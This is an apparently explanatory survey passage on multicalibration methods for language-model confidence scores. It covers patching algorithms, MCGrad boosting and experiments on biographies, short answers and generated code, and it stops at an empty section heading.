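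In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study scores of this intermediate kind, which are both multiaccurate and calibrated overall. They show that this combination, which they call calibrated multiaccuracy, is much stronger than multiaccuracy alone. For example, a user may turn the score into a yes-or-no verdict by accepting answers that score above one half. With calibrated multiaccuracy, that verdict correlates with the outcomes at least as well as the best rule in the class. With multiaccuracy alone, a rule in the class can have a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes even when no verdict based on the score correlates with them at all. Calibrated multiaccuracy needs about as much data and computation as multiaccuracy, and considerably less than multicalibration. It would be reasonable for someone who needs only such verdicts, but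 not for the student in the example.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill in more of the range between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. They consider conditions of the form

|E[*g*(*x*) · *w*(*f*(*x*)) · (*y* − *f*(*x*))]| ≤ α,

where *w* is a function that gives more weight to some scores than to others. If *w* is always 1, the condition is multiaccuracy. If *w* can single out any narrow interval of scores, it is full multicalibration. Degree-*k* multicalibration uses powers of the score up to *k* − 1, so degree 2 adds the single weight *w*(*f*) = *f* to multiaccuracy.

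That one addition is enough to reveal the error in the table. For history, the average of *f* · (*y* − *f*) is (0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.01 instead of zero. For chemistry it is −0.01. Exact degree-2 multicalibration implies that the scores in a group vary no more than the true probabilities do. If every chemistry answer had the same 70% chance of being correct, every chemistry score would have to be 0.7. Low-degree versions also need fewer labelled examples. The saving is exponential in the number of possible outcomes, but an answer can only be correct or wrong, so for confidence scores the saving is smaller, a power of 1/α.

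### From one group to every input

If the class contains only the group of all answers, that group's share is 1 and multicalibration reduces to ordinary calibration. At the other extreme, each question-answer pair is its own group. Such a group has only one level set, so exact multicalibration requires the score to equal the pair's true probability of correctness.

With any positive tolerance, however, single-member groups have almost no effect, because a pair that makes up less than a fraction α of the data can have any score. Larger groups can still force scores close to the truth if the class contains every possible subset, because it then includes the set of all pairs whose score is too low and the set of all pairs whose score is too high. If the total error on each of these two sets, averaged over the whole data set, is at most ε, then the average absolute distance between score and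 true probability is at most 2ε. But finding the two sets is as hard as knowing the true probabilities.

Between these extremes, the number of groups matters less than whether they separate cases that differ in accuracy. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, point out that giving every case the overall average remains approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly chosen groups. Each random group has nearly the same accuracy as the whole, so none of them reveals that the score fails to tell cases apart. They also prove that multicalibration forces the score to match the true probabilities if and only if, on every part of the data where the true probability varies, some function in the class predicts outcomes better than the best constant does. The class may include functions with any numerical value as well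 as yes-or-no groups.

Fedorova and colleagues give an example of what multicalibration over a limited class can miss. They had multicalibrated a confidence score by topic for answers from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. On new computer-security questions, answers with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, while the average scores were almost identical, at 75.6% and 76.4%. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore have seen which answers to doubt, even though the score looked well calibrated for the topic.

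### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

The outcome indistinguishability of Dwork and colleagues gives another way to understand the guarantee. Take a real question-answer pair *x* and discard the label that records whether the answer is correct. Then simulate a new label by tossing a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability *f*(*x*). A test is a program that receives a pair with either its real or its simulated label and outputs 0 or 1. The score is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test *A* in the class satisfies

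|P(*A* outputs 1 on real labels) − P(*A* outputs 1 on simulated labels)| ≤ ε.

A test that outputs 1 for correct citations shows that the score of 0.8 is too high. It outputs 1 on 32.5% of the real data but 40% of the simulated data. This 7.5-point difference is the 15-point gap between the score and the citations' actual accuracy, multiplied by one half because citations are half of the data. The same calculation works for any group, so outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy when the tests receive only the pair and its label.

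Tests that also receive the pair's score are more powerful. In the history and chemistry example, correct chemistry answers make up 35% of both the real and the simulated data, so a test for them finds no difference. Correct chemistry answers scored 0.8 make up 17.5% of the real data and 20% of the simulated data, so a test for those does find a difference. With tests of this kind, outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration. Every class of tests has a closely related class of groups and vice versa, although the tolerances change somewhat when converting between them.

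Dwork and colleagues then consider tests that can also obtain the scores of other cases. If those cases are fixed in advance, this adds little, because their scores could be built into the test. Tests gain more power when they can choose the other cases after receiving the original one. For a language model, such a test could reword the question and obtain the new score. A change in score would not be enough to fail the model, because the change would be the same with real and simulated labels. But the test could select the answers whose scores drop after rewording and check whether they are correct as often as their original scores imply.

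The most powerful tests receive the full code of the program that computes the score. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) calls predictors that pass tests larger than themselves "supersimulators," and notes that Dwork and colleagues' result for tests that receive the code implies that such predictors exist.

Withstanding the stronger tests can take a great deal of computation. For tests that receive at most the score, a circuit about 1/ε² times the size of the tests is enough. The known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε² when tests can query the score, and even faster when they can read the code. Dwork and colleagues also show that much of the computation needed to withstand queries is probably unavoidable, assuming that a well-studied counting problem on networks is as hard as it appears. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query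 a scoring program, since past predictions alone support only weaker tests.

Scores can pass every test in a class without matching the true probabilities. Suppose that half of all outcomes are certain to be 1 and the other half certain to be 0, but no efficient program can tell which are which. A score of one half for every case would pass every efficient test, yet differ from the true probability by one half every time. The score would still be a good guide for anyone limited to efficient computation, because they could not do better.

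### The same terms for claims in text

| Term | In lending | For a claim in text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | An applicant, as recorded in the data | A question together with the model's answer |
| Outcome | Whether the applicant repays | Whether the answer is correct |
| Group | Applicants whose records satisfy a rule | Question-answer pairs that satisfy a rule, such as "the question is in Korean" |
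| Computation | A program that checks the rule, such as a small decision tree | A program that checks the rule, possibly another language model |

Two different answers to the same question count as two individuals, so a rule can depend on the answer as well as the question. For example, it can select answers that give an exact date. It cannot select answers that turned out to be wrong, because that would use the outcome the confidence report is meant to predict.

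Text has no ready-made columns like the income and age in a lender's records, so Detommaso and colleagues construct their groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Fedorova and colleagues also use the model's written reasoning, which allows groups such as "the reasoning expresses uncertainty". They distinguish these from groups like medical questions, where users need the confidence scores to be calibrated within the group. Users don't need that guarantee for answers with hesitant reasoning, but including such groups can make the score more accurate for everyone.

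The limit on computation matters even more for text than for loans, because a program can often check a claim directly. Reporting 0.65 for every academic citation is reasonable for a reader who can't tell real citations from invented ones. But a program that can search a library catalogue could separate most of them, and 0.65 would be far too low for the citations it finds there and far too high for the rest. Dwork and colleagues anticipate that when richer information about each case becomes available, a score that passed every earlier test may fail new ones. Correction can then resume from where it stopped.

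## How a confidence score is corrected until it is multicalibrated

Histogram binning calibrates a score in a single pass because each answer is in exactly one level set, so correcting the answers scored 0.8 does not affect those scored 0.7. But an answer can belong to more than one group. It can be both a citation and a piece of medical information, for example, and the two groups may call for different corrections. The usual solution is to correct one group at a time until no group needs it. Correcting one group can worsen the calibration of another, but the process still ends because each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero.

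### Patching

Detommaso and colleagues call their version of this procedure iterative grouped histogram binning. It is a variant of the algorithm Hébert-Johnson and colleagues presented when they introduced multicalibration, and it needs a starting score, calibration data, a list of groups and a tolerance α. Below, a cell is the set of answers in one group that share one score, and its bias is its accuracy minus that score.

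1. Round every score to the nearest point on a grid from 0 to 1 with steps of about α.
2. Multiply each group's calibration error by the group's share of the data. If no result exceeds α, stop.
3. Otherwise, search all the cells for the one with the largest product of share and squared bias.
4. Shift the scores in that cell by its bias, so that they equal its observed accuracy. Round them to the grid and return to step 2.

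Each shift is called a patch. Rounding keeps the number of different scores fixed. Without it, every patch could create a new score, and the level sets would soon contain too few examples to measure calibration error.

To score a new answer, a program goes through the patches in the order the procedure made them. Each patch shifts the score only if the answer is in the patched group and currently has the patched score. The program must determine which groups the answer belongs to, which can take extra calls to a language model if the groups come from yes-or-no questions about the prompt.

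### Why the patching stops

Take a cell with share *w*, score *p* and bias *d*. For an answer with outcome *y*, the patch changes the squared error from (*p* − *y*)² to (*p* + *d* − *y*)². The reduction is

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *d* − *y*)² = 2*d*(*y* − *p*) − *d*².

The average of *y* − *p* over the cell is the bias *d*, so the average reduction is 2*d*² − *d*² = *d*². The cell makes up a share *w* of the data and the other answers keep their scores, so the Brier score falls by exactly *wd*². Step 3 maximizes this product, so, before rounding, the procedure always makes the patch that lowers the Brier score most. In the lecture notes *Uncertain*, Roth proves the same result for a shift applied to all scores at once. His version also covers sets of answers whose scores differ.

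Each patch lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4. If a group fails the test in step 2, the products for its cells add up to more than α. The grid has roughly 1/α scores, so at least one product exceeds α²/2. Rounding then moves the corrected scores by at most α/2, which raises the Brier score by at most α²/4 and leaves a net gain of at least α²/4. Since the Brier score starts at 1 or less, the patching must end. Detommaso and colleagues give a bound of fewer than 4/α² rounds, or 40,000 for α = 0.01. Only the first rounding of the original scores can make the Brier score worse, by about α at most.

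Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a similar argument to bound the size of the scoring program. Their algorithm starts from a score of one half for everyone and ignores very small cells. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, each patched cell contains at least about α²γ of the population and has a bias of at least about α/2. Each patch therefore gains at least an amount proportional to α⁴γ, so the number of patches is at most proportional to 1/(α⁴γ). Each patch adds one membership check to the program. If a check takes a circuit of size *s*, the program's size is at most proportional to *s*/(α⁴γ), as described earlier.

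The number of groups does not appear in this formula. A class could contain billions of groups, and the finished program would check only the ones that needed a patch. Finding those groups is much harder, because a plain search has to examine the whole class.

They also prove that the correction reduces accuracy very little, if at all. For any existing score, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error exceeds the original's by less than 6α. If the correction changes the original scores a lot, it improves them. A developer can therefore start from the best available confidence score and lose little of its accuracy by correcting it.

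### A worked example

Suppose a model's answers are split equally among four kinds, and all have a score of 0.8. The three groups are the set of all answers, the citations and the medical answers. The tolerance is 0.0005, and the grid has steps of 0.0005. Every score in this example lies on the grid, so rounding has no effect.

| Kind of answer | Accuracy | Start | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
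|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither citation nor medical | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Medical only | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Citation only | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Gain** | | | 0.01125 | 0.01125 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.14875 | 0.1375 | 0.136875 | 0.13625 |

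At the start, the score is calibrated over all answers. Medical answers are 77% correct, so their bias is −0.03 and their product is 0.5 × 0.03² = 0.00045. Citations are 65% correct, and their product is larger, at 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. The first patch therefore lowers the score for citations to 0.65.

That patch breaks the calibration over all answers, because the only answers still scored 0.8 are the non-citations, and 95% of them are correct. The second patch raises their score to 0.95, which reduces the mean squared error by another 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125.

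Among the answers scored 0.65, the medical ones are right 60% of the time. They make up a quarter of the data, so lowering their score to 0.60 reduces the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.05² = 0.000625. After this change, the citations still scored 0.65 are too low, because they are right 70% of the time. The fourth patch raises their score to 0.70 and reduces the error by the same amount.

The procedure could correct medical citations separately even though nobody had listed them as a group. This was possible because, after the first patch, only citations had a score of 0.65, and the medical answers with that score were exactly the medical citations.

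Medical answers scored 0.95 are still 94% correct, but the product for this cell is 0.25 × 0.01² = 0.000025, well within the tolerance, so the procedure stops after four patches. The general upper bound for this tolerance is 16 million patches.

### Overfitting on small cells

The proofs about Detommaso and colleagues' procedure apply to the calibration data, and its results on new answers can differ. Suppose a cell contains four labelled answers scored 0.8, and 80% of new answers of this kind are correct. There is a 41% chance that all four labelled answers are correct, in which case a patch would raise the score to 1. The cell's average squared error would then fall from 0.04 to zero on the calibration data but rise from 0.16 to 0.20 on new answers.

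If a score *p* is already right and the cell has *n* labelled answers, patching it adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the expected squared error on new answers. On the calibration data, the patch appears to reduce the error by the same amount. With a score of 0.8, the added error is 0.04 for four answers and 0.0004 for 400. Small cells are common. With 2,000 labelled answers and 20 different scores, a group with 5% of the data averages five answers per cell. The search for cells to patch adds to the error because it favours cells where chance has exaggerated the bias.

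The usual bounds on sampling error assume a list of groups fixed in advance, but each patch changes the scores and so determines which cells the procedure checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the information the procedure gets from the data. The procedure sends a cell's current average score to an intermediate program. If the score is close to the observed accuracy, the program reports only that it is close enough. Otherwise it returns an estimate of the accuracy with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, which protects individual records in a data set, and it lets many patches safely reuse the same labelled answers.

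Detommaso and colleagues make the method more practical with three changes and call the result iterative grouped linear binning. The first change is larger cells. Instead of the medical answers scored exactly 0.7, a cell may contain all those scored 0.7 or lower, or all those scored 0.7 or higher. If the average error is zero for medical answers scored up to 0.7 and also for those scored up to 0.6, it must be zero for those in between. As the interval shrinks, this gives the original requirement for each single score, provided that accuracy varies continuously with the score. The equivalence holds only for perfect multicalibration. When there is a tolerance, a small average error over a wide range of scores can hide a large error at one of them.

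The second change follows from the first. The scores in these larger cells differ, so adding the same amount to all of them may be a poor correction. The new patch works on the log-odds of a score *f*, which are log(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and replaces them with

*a* + *b* × (old log-odds).

The constant *a* raises or lowers all the scores, and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. The procedure fits both by minimizing the squared error in the cell.

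The last change is early stopping. The researchers set aside some of the labelled answers as validation data and stop when a patch no longer lowers the Brier score on them. Every patch should lower the score on the calibration data, so a patch that doesn't lower it on the validation data suggests overfitting. The procedure also stops if the cell it selects is too small.

In tests on language models, the larger cells accounted for most of the improvement, and linear patches without the larger cells usually did worse than the original patches. With early stopping, the procedure may end before it meets the chosen tolerance. The proof of termination then no longer shows that the score is multicalibrated, so someone has to check this on fresh data.

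### A cheaper correction for group averages

Group-conditional logistic regression corrects all the groups at once. It gives each group *g* a coefficient λ_*g* and sets

new log-odds = old log-odds + Σ λ_*g* *g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is in the group and 0 otherwise. A standard fitting program chooses the coefficients that minimize the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome.

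The derivative of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is simply the new score minus the outcome. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, so

E[*g*(*x*) · (new score − *y*)] = 0 for every group *g*.

The average score in every group equals the group's accuracy, so the scores are multiaccurate. Detommaso and colleagues' proof for the logistic version relies on an inequality that can fail when the scores in a group differ, but the argument here does not use that inequality.

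On the four kinds of answer above, a single fit does slightly better than the four patches. It comes within 0.0004 of all four accuracies and has a Brier score of 0.1362. It suits this example because being medical happens to lower the log-odds of a correct answer by nearly the same amount among citations (0.44) and other answers (0.43), so one coefficient works for both.

The regression can miss biases that cancel out within a subject, as they do in the history and chemistry example from the previous section. Each subject's average score already equals its accuracy, so the best coefficients are zero and the regression changes nothing. Patching would find a bias of 10 points in each of the four cells, and correcting them all would lower the Brier score by 0.01. The regression is a sensible first attempt when labelled answers are scarce, but its result needs a separate check at each score.

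### MCGrad: multicalibration with boosted trees

Patching is closely related to boosting, which builds a strong predictor from many weak ones by fitting each to the errors left by those before it. Globus-Harris and colleagues make the connection explicit with an algorithm called LSBoost. It fits a separate regression to the answers in each level set, replaces the answers' scores with the regression's predictions, rounds the new scores, and repeats until the overall squared error stops falling. A regression can correct many groups in a level set at once, whereas a patch corrects only one.

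*MCGrad* describes a boosting method of the same name that Meta uses in production. Its weak predictors are small decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions about their features. Each round has three steps.

1. Fit a series of trees to the labelled data, using both the features of each case and its current score as inputs.
2. Add the output of the trees to the log-odds of the current score, and multiply the result by a single fitted constant.
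3. Use the new score as the input to the next round, unless the log loss on validation data has stopped falling.

Because the current score is one of the inputs, a tree can split first on whether a question is medical and then on whether its score is above 0.7. The questions that meet both conditions form a cell much like those in patching. Users therefore only have to supply features, not a list of groups. Meta's engineers found this important because many of their colleagues struggled to say which groups needed protection.

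One round is usually not enough. If *f*₀ is the old score and *f*₁ the new one, a round ensures approximately that

E[*h*(*x*, *f*₀(*x*)) · (*y* − *f*₁(*x*))] = 0

for every tree *h*. The new scores are right on average in cells defined by the old scores, but multicalibration requires them to be right in cells defined by the new scores. If the scores stop changing from round to round, the two conditions become the same. In tests on 11 public data sets, stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of them. On four of the larger sets, the method ran for between 20 and 35 rounds.

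The original paper did not prove that the scores converge. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the missing proof. It shows that if each round fits its trees almost optimally and the updates are small enough, the smallest change between successive scores in *T* rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* on the training data, and so does the bound on the multicalibration error. The bound for new data requires the weak predictors to respond smoothly to the current score, which ordinary trees with sharp cut-offs do not. That bound also improves slowly, and halving it takes about 64 times as much data. The paper's experiments confirm that early stopping is necessary.

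MCGrad has another protection against overfitting. A tree that can sort cases by their current score may isolate a few with very high scores that all happened to turn out positive, and then push those scores towards 1. To prevent this, MCGrad requires the sum of *f*(1 − *f*) over the cases in each final division of a tree to reach a minimum, which was 20 in the tested version. A division needs 80 cases to reach that minimum if they all have a score of 0.5, but about 2,020 if they all have a score of 0.99.

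### How well MCGrad works

The 11 public data sets cover outcomes such as income, health insurance and loan default, and the starting scores came from logistic regression. The measure of error was the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, calculated both for a short list of groups chosen in advance and for a much larger collection generated from the features. The researchers compared MCGrad with the original patching algorithm, a single-round boosting method, and isotonic regression, which recalibrates scores without using groups.

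| Method | Error reduction, large collection | Error reduction, short list | Time per prediction with 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | About 20 microseconds |
| One-round boosting | 11.9% | 51% | 1,292 microseconds |
| Original patching | 1.4% | 36% | 5,019 microseconds |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% | Not reported |

The results for the large collection overstate MCGrad's advantage, because one-round boosting and patching received only the short list of groups. On that list, MCGrad's average lead over one-round boosting was small, and it had the lowest error on only five of the 11 data sets. Its advantage in speed is much clearer.

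The comparison also shows that a correction may do little for groups left off the list. On one data set from a US census survey, patching reduced the error on the listed groups from 9.1 to 5.2 but increased it on the large collection from 52.4 to 54.5. MCGrad reduced the two errors to 3.2 and 5.9.

Meta then tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use that already had Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits two constants to the log-odds. MCGrad performed significantly better on 24 and replaced the earlier version. Among 120 models on another platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% and ECE for 86%. In the worst tenth of cases, however, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. The engineers examined a sample of the failures and attributed most to mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations.

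These results are impressive for a method in everyday use, but the production metrics all measure overall performance, not calibration within groups. The results are therefore better evidence that MCGrad is practical than that it made the production models multicalibrated.

Researchers also disagree about how often such methods are necessary. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) found that models that are already calibrated tend to be fairly well multicalibrated, and that ordinary calibration methods sometimes achieve multicalibration. Meta's engineers dispute this because isotonic regression did much worse than MCGrad in their tests. The choice of groups may explain part of the disagreement, since it is easier to calibrate a model on a few broad groups than on a large collection generated from every feature.

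Meta's engineers have not explored MCGrad on text. They suggest using embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, as features. The trees could then correct only the errors that the embeddings let them separate.

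## Experiments that multicalibrate language model confidence

All the correction methods need to know which groups an answer belongs to. Text has no ready-made groups, so researchers have to construct them first. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 constructed groups and used them to correct confidence in short answers, biographies, computer code and answers with written reasoning. Their gains over ordinary calibration range from zero to very large, depending on the groups, the algorithm and the amount of labelled data.

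### Making groups out of text

One option is to cluster the questions automatically by their embeddings, which are similar for questions with similar meanings. Detommaso and colleagues compress each embedding to 20 numbers, add the starting confidence score, and fit a statistical model that sorts the questions into clusters. Fedorova and colleagues use a similar method but leave out the confidence score and let the clusters overlap. They obtained 39 clusters on the multi-subject benchmark MMLU, and 38% of the questions belonged to more than one. Many clusters match recognisable subjects. For example, one contains nearly all the chemistry questions (62 of 63 at high-school level and 28 of 31 at college level). Clustering needs no labels, but it may produce groups that no user cares about.

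Another way to group questions is to ask a language model about each one. Detommaso and colleagues suggest yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. In their experiments, a model listed overlapping categories, including "basic arithmetic", "common misconceptions" and "hypothetical scenarios", and sorted the questions into them. People can understand these groups and easily add more. However, every new answer requires extra calls to a model, which may sort some questions wrongly.

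For some kinds of text, a program can assign groups by looking up or measuring facts. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) studies biographies and takes its groups from Wikidata, a public database. The groups are based on each person's nationality, sex or gender, whether the person plays professional sport or has an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties Wikidata lists for the person, a rough measure of fame. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) groups computer programs by programming language, length and complexity. Such groups take little computation, but the necessary facts may be missing in ordinary use. For instance, Campos and colleagues measure complexity by a benchmark's difficulty labels when it has them, but a programmer's own request would have no such label.

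When a model writes out its reasoning, that text can also be used to define groups. Fedorova and colleagues give the reasoning to a second model, Gemma4-31B, which answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the method does not require it to, because a group is useful whenever the confidence score is wrong on it.

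### Four older models on six question sets

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to language models' confidence in their answers. They tested StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B, all far weaker than current models, on six sets of questions. The starting score was P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The researchers kept the highest-scoring of several possible answers to each question. They used 80% of the data for correction and the rest for testing.

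They compared two ordinary methods, histogram binning and a rescaling method similar to Platt scaling, with three that use groups: the original patching procedure, their modified version with larger cells and early stopping, and group-conditional logistic regression. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the four models, with clusters as the groups.

| Question set | Raw score | Better ordinary method | Original patching | Better of modified patching and group regression |
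|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which lowered the Brier score by 10% to 57%. Using groups lowered it further, by less than 2% on every set. The original patching procedure did worse than both ordinary methods on all six sets, which confirms that overfitting is a serious problem in practice.

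On MathQA the groups made no difference. The two ordinary methods and the two better group methods all classified 77.8% of the answers correctly when a score above one half counted as "right". This would happen if 22.2% of the answers were right and the methods gave every answer a score below one half. A constant score of 0.222 would then have a Brier score of 0.173, the same as theirs. The starting score apparently carried almost no information about which answers were right, and the clusters did not add any.

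Detommaso and colleagues also measured the group calibration error within each of 16 MMLU topics. For this test, they formed the groups from a model's guesses at the topics and checked the results against the benchmark's own topic labels. Half of the topics appear below.

| Topic | Raw score | Histogram binning | Rescaling | Modified patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
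| Security | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Psychology | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Computer science | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Political science | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Modified patching had the lowest error on ten of the 16 topics. Plain histogram binning, which ignores topics, was best on computer science, political science, psychology and religion, and its error on religion was about half that of modified patching. In the miscellaneous category, modified patching raised the error slightly above its uncorrected level. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since results varied widely between models. For religion, the standard deviation of the error across the four models was 0.034.

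How much modified patching seems to help also depends on the baseline. In medicine, it looks about nine times better than histogram binning but hardly better than rescaling. Group regression is essentially rescaling with a term added for each group, and the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.0004 on any topic, so the model's topic guesses added almost nothing to the regression. These results are good evidence for calibrating P(True) but only weak evidence for doing so by group.

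### Claims in biographies

Liu and Wu make a much stronger case for groups. They asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a collection of real Google queries and the related Wikipedia articles. A model then split each biography into separate claims and judged whether Wikipedia supported them. This gave 206,620 labelled claims for Llama and 297,714 for Mistral. Liu and Wu formed groups from the Wikidata attributes, singly and in pairs, and dropped any group that contained less than 5% of the test data, which left 77 groups.

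One of the starting scores was self-consistency. The model wrote four more biographies of the same person, and the score was the share of them that contained the claim. The table shows squared calibration errors for Llama's self-consistency scores, averaged over ten random splits of the people, with 80% used for correction and 20% for testing.

| Method | All claims | Average over groups | Worst group |
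|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.32291 | 0.33352 | 0.42343 |
| Histogram binning | 0.00875 | 0.01597 | 0.07711 |
| Platt scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00636 | 0.05791 |
| Patching | 0.00038 | 0.00289 | 0.01481 |
| Group regression | 0.00015 | 0.00111 | 0.00628 |

After Platt scaling, which rescales the scores without using groups, the worst group's error was about 263 times the overall error. The ratio is high partly because the errors are squared and the overall error is tiny. In ordinary units, the typical gap between score and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points over all claims and 24 points in the worst group, a difference that the overall error alone does not reveal. Group regression reduced the worst gap to about 8 points.

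The worst group was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 properties in Wikidata. For both models, the five groups that gained most from the correction were all groups of people with few Wikidata properties. Liu and Wu suggest that these people also appear less often in the models' training data. Labelling mistakes may explain part of the error, because a true claim about a little-known person could be missing from Wikipedia.

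Group information also made the scores more accurate overall. For Llama's self-consistency scores, the Brier score fell from 0.152 with Platt scaling to 0.143 with group regression, and the highest Brier score in any group fell from 0.285 to 0.235. Liu and Wu also tried stated confidence, but the numbers the models wrote were somewhat unreliable, so they asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and added up the five possible ratings, each weighted by the probability that the model gave it. With group regression, these weighted ratings had a Brier score of 0.150, slightly better than the 0.152 for self-consistency without groups. Using a few facts about the person therefore helped about as much as generating four extra biographies. For Mistral, the weighted ratings with groups scored 0.161, close to the 0.159 for self-consistency without groups.

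Even simple patching worked well here, probably because the cells were large. The researchers used only five score levels, so a group with 5% of Llama's claims averaged more than 1,600 labelled claims per cell. When they repeated the experiment with 683 people and 17,605 claims, the benefits shrank. The worst group's error was 30% lower with group regression than with Platt scaling (0.035 versus 0.050), whereas it was 89% lower in the larger experiment. The Brier scores reported for the smaller experiment are probably a copying mistake, because they are nearly identical to those for the larger one and do not fit the smaller experiment's calibration errors.

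Liu and Wu also tried to guarantee the accuracy of a whole biography by removing doubtful claims until all the remaining ones are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the five groups where group information helped most, one method missed the 90% target for Mistral's biographies by an average of 7.3 points without that information and 1.7 points with it. Adding the information made no difference when there were only 683 people.

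### Generated code

Code is a good test case because a computer can check whether it is correct. Campos and colleagues had three models write ten solutions to each of 5,714 programming problems from three benchmarks. The models were Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests. They kept all solutions to a problem in the same data split, so they never tested a correction on a problem they had used to fit it. The confidence score before correction was the average token probability over the model's whole output, including its reasoning.

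They report the Brier skill score. If a fraction *a* of all solutions are correct, a constant score of *a* has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), and the skill score is

1 − (Brier score) / (*a*(1 − *a*)).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, zero for always predicting a model's average accuracy, and negative for anything worse. Before correction, every score was negative, so the models' average accuracy would have been a better predictor than their confidence. The table compares four corrections, with a linear version of group regression in the last column. Results for DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench are missing because the researchers could not reliably extract its code.

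| Benchmark | Model | Better ordinary method | Original patching | Modified patching | Linear group regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.383 | 0.232 | 0.480 | 0.463 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | 0.237 | 0.412 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | 0.066 | −0.237 | 0.221 | 0.304 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | 0.069 | −1.856 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.125 | −0.747 | 0.151 | 0.242 |
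| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | 0.160 | −0.122 | 0.317 | 0.297 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | 0.097 | −0.038 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| McEval | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.112 | −0.039 | 0.479 | 0.447 |

Modified patching and linear group regression beat ordinary calibration in all eight cases, often by a wide margin. The original patching procedure did worse than ordinary calibration in seven of the eight and worse than the constant in six. The logistic form of group regression, which had worked well on biographies, did worse than ordinary calibration in six. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will help just because it uses groups.

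The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably came from identifying outputs with no executable code. GPT-OSS's failures there usually had none, and 90.8% of its solutions were correct when it did produce some. Grouping outputs by code length could identify many of these failures, but so could checking whether the output contains any code. Qwen3-Coder's gain is more informative because it persisted after the researchers removed outputs without code. Its skill score was then 0.278 with histogram binning and 0.416 with modified patching.

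In the same comparison, however, histogram binning had a lower ECE than modified patching, 0.050 against 0.069. The difference was larger when the starting score used only the code's tokens, 0.014 against 0.093. The complexity groups cover every program, so a score calibrated within each group would also be calibrated overall. Modified patching therefore made the scores more informative but did not achieve multicalibration on new problems.

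On McEval, which covers 40 programming languages, grouping by language was the most useful and grouping by complexity was the least useful. For Rust programs by Qwen3-Coder, the group calibration error was 0.556 before correction, 0.250 after Platt scaling and 0.036 after modified patching. The square roots of these errors give typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 75, 50 and 19 percentage points. For Lua, modified patching did slightly worse than Platt scaling, with an error of 0.033 against 0.031.

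### Groups from written reasoning

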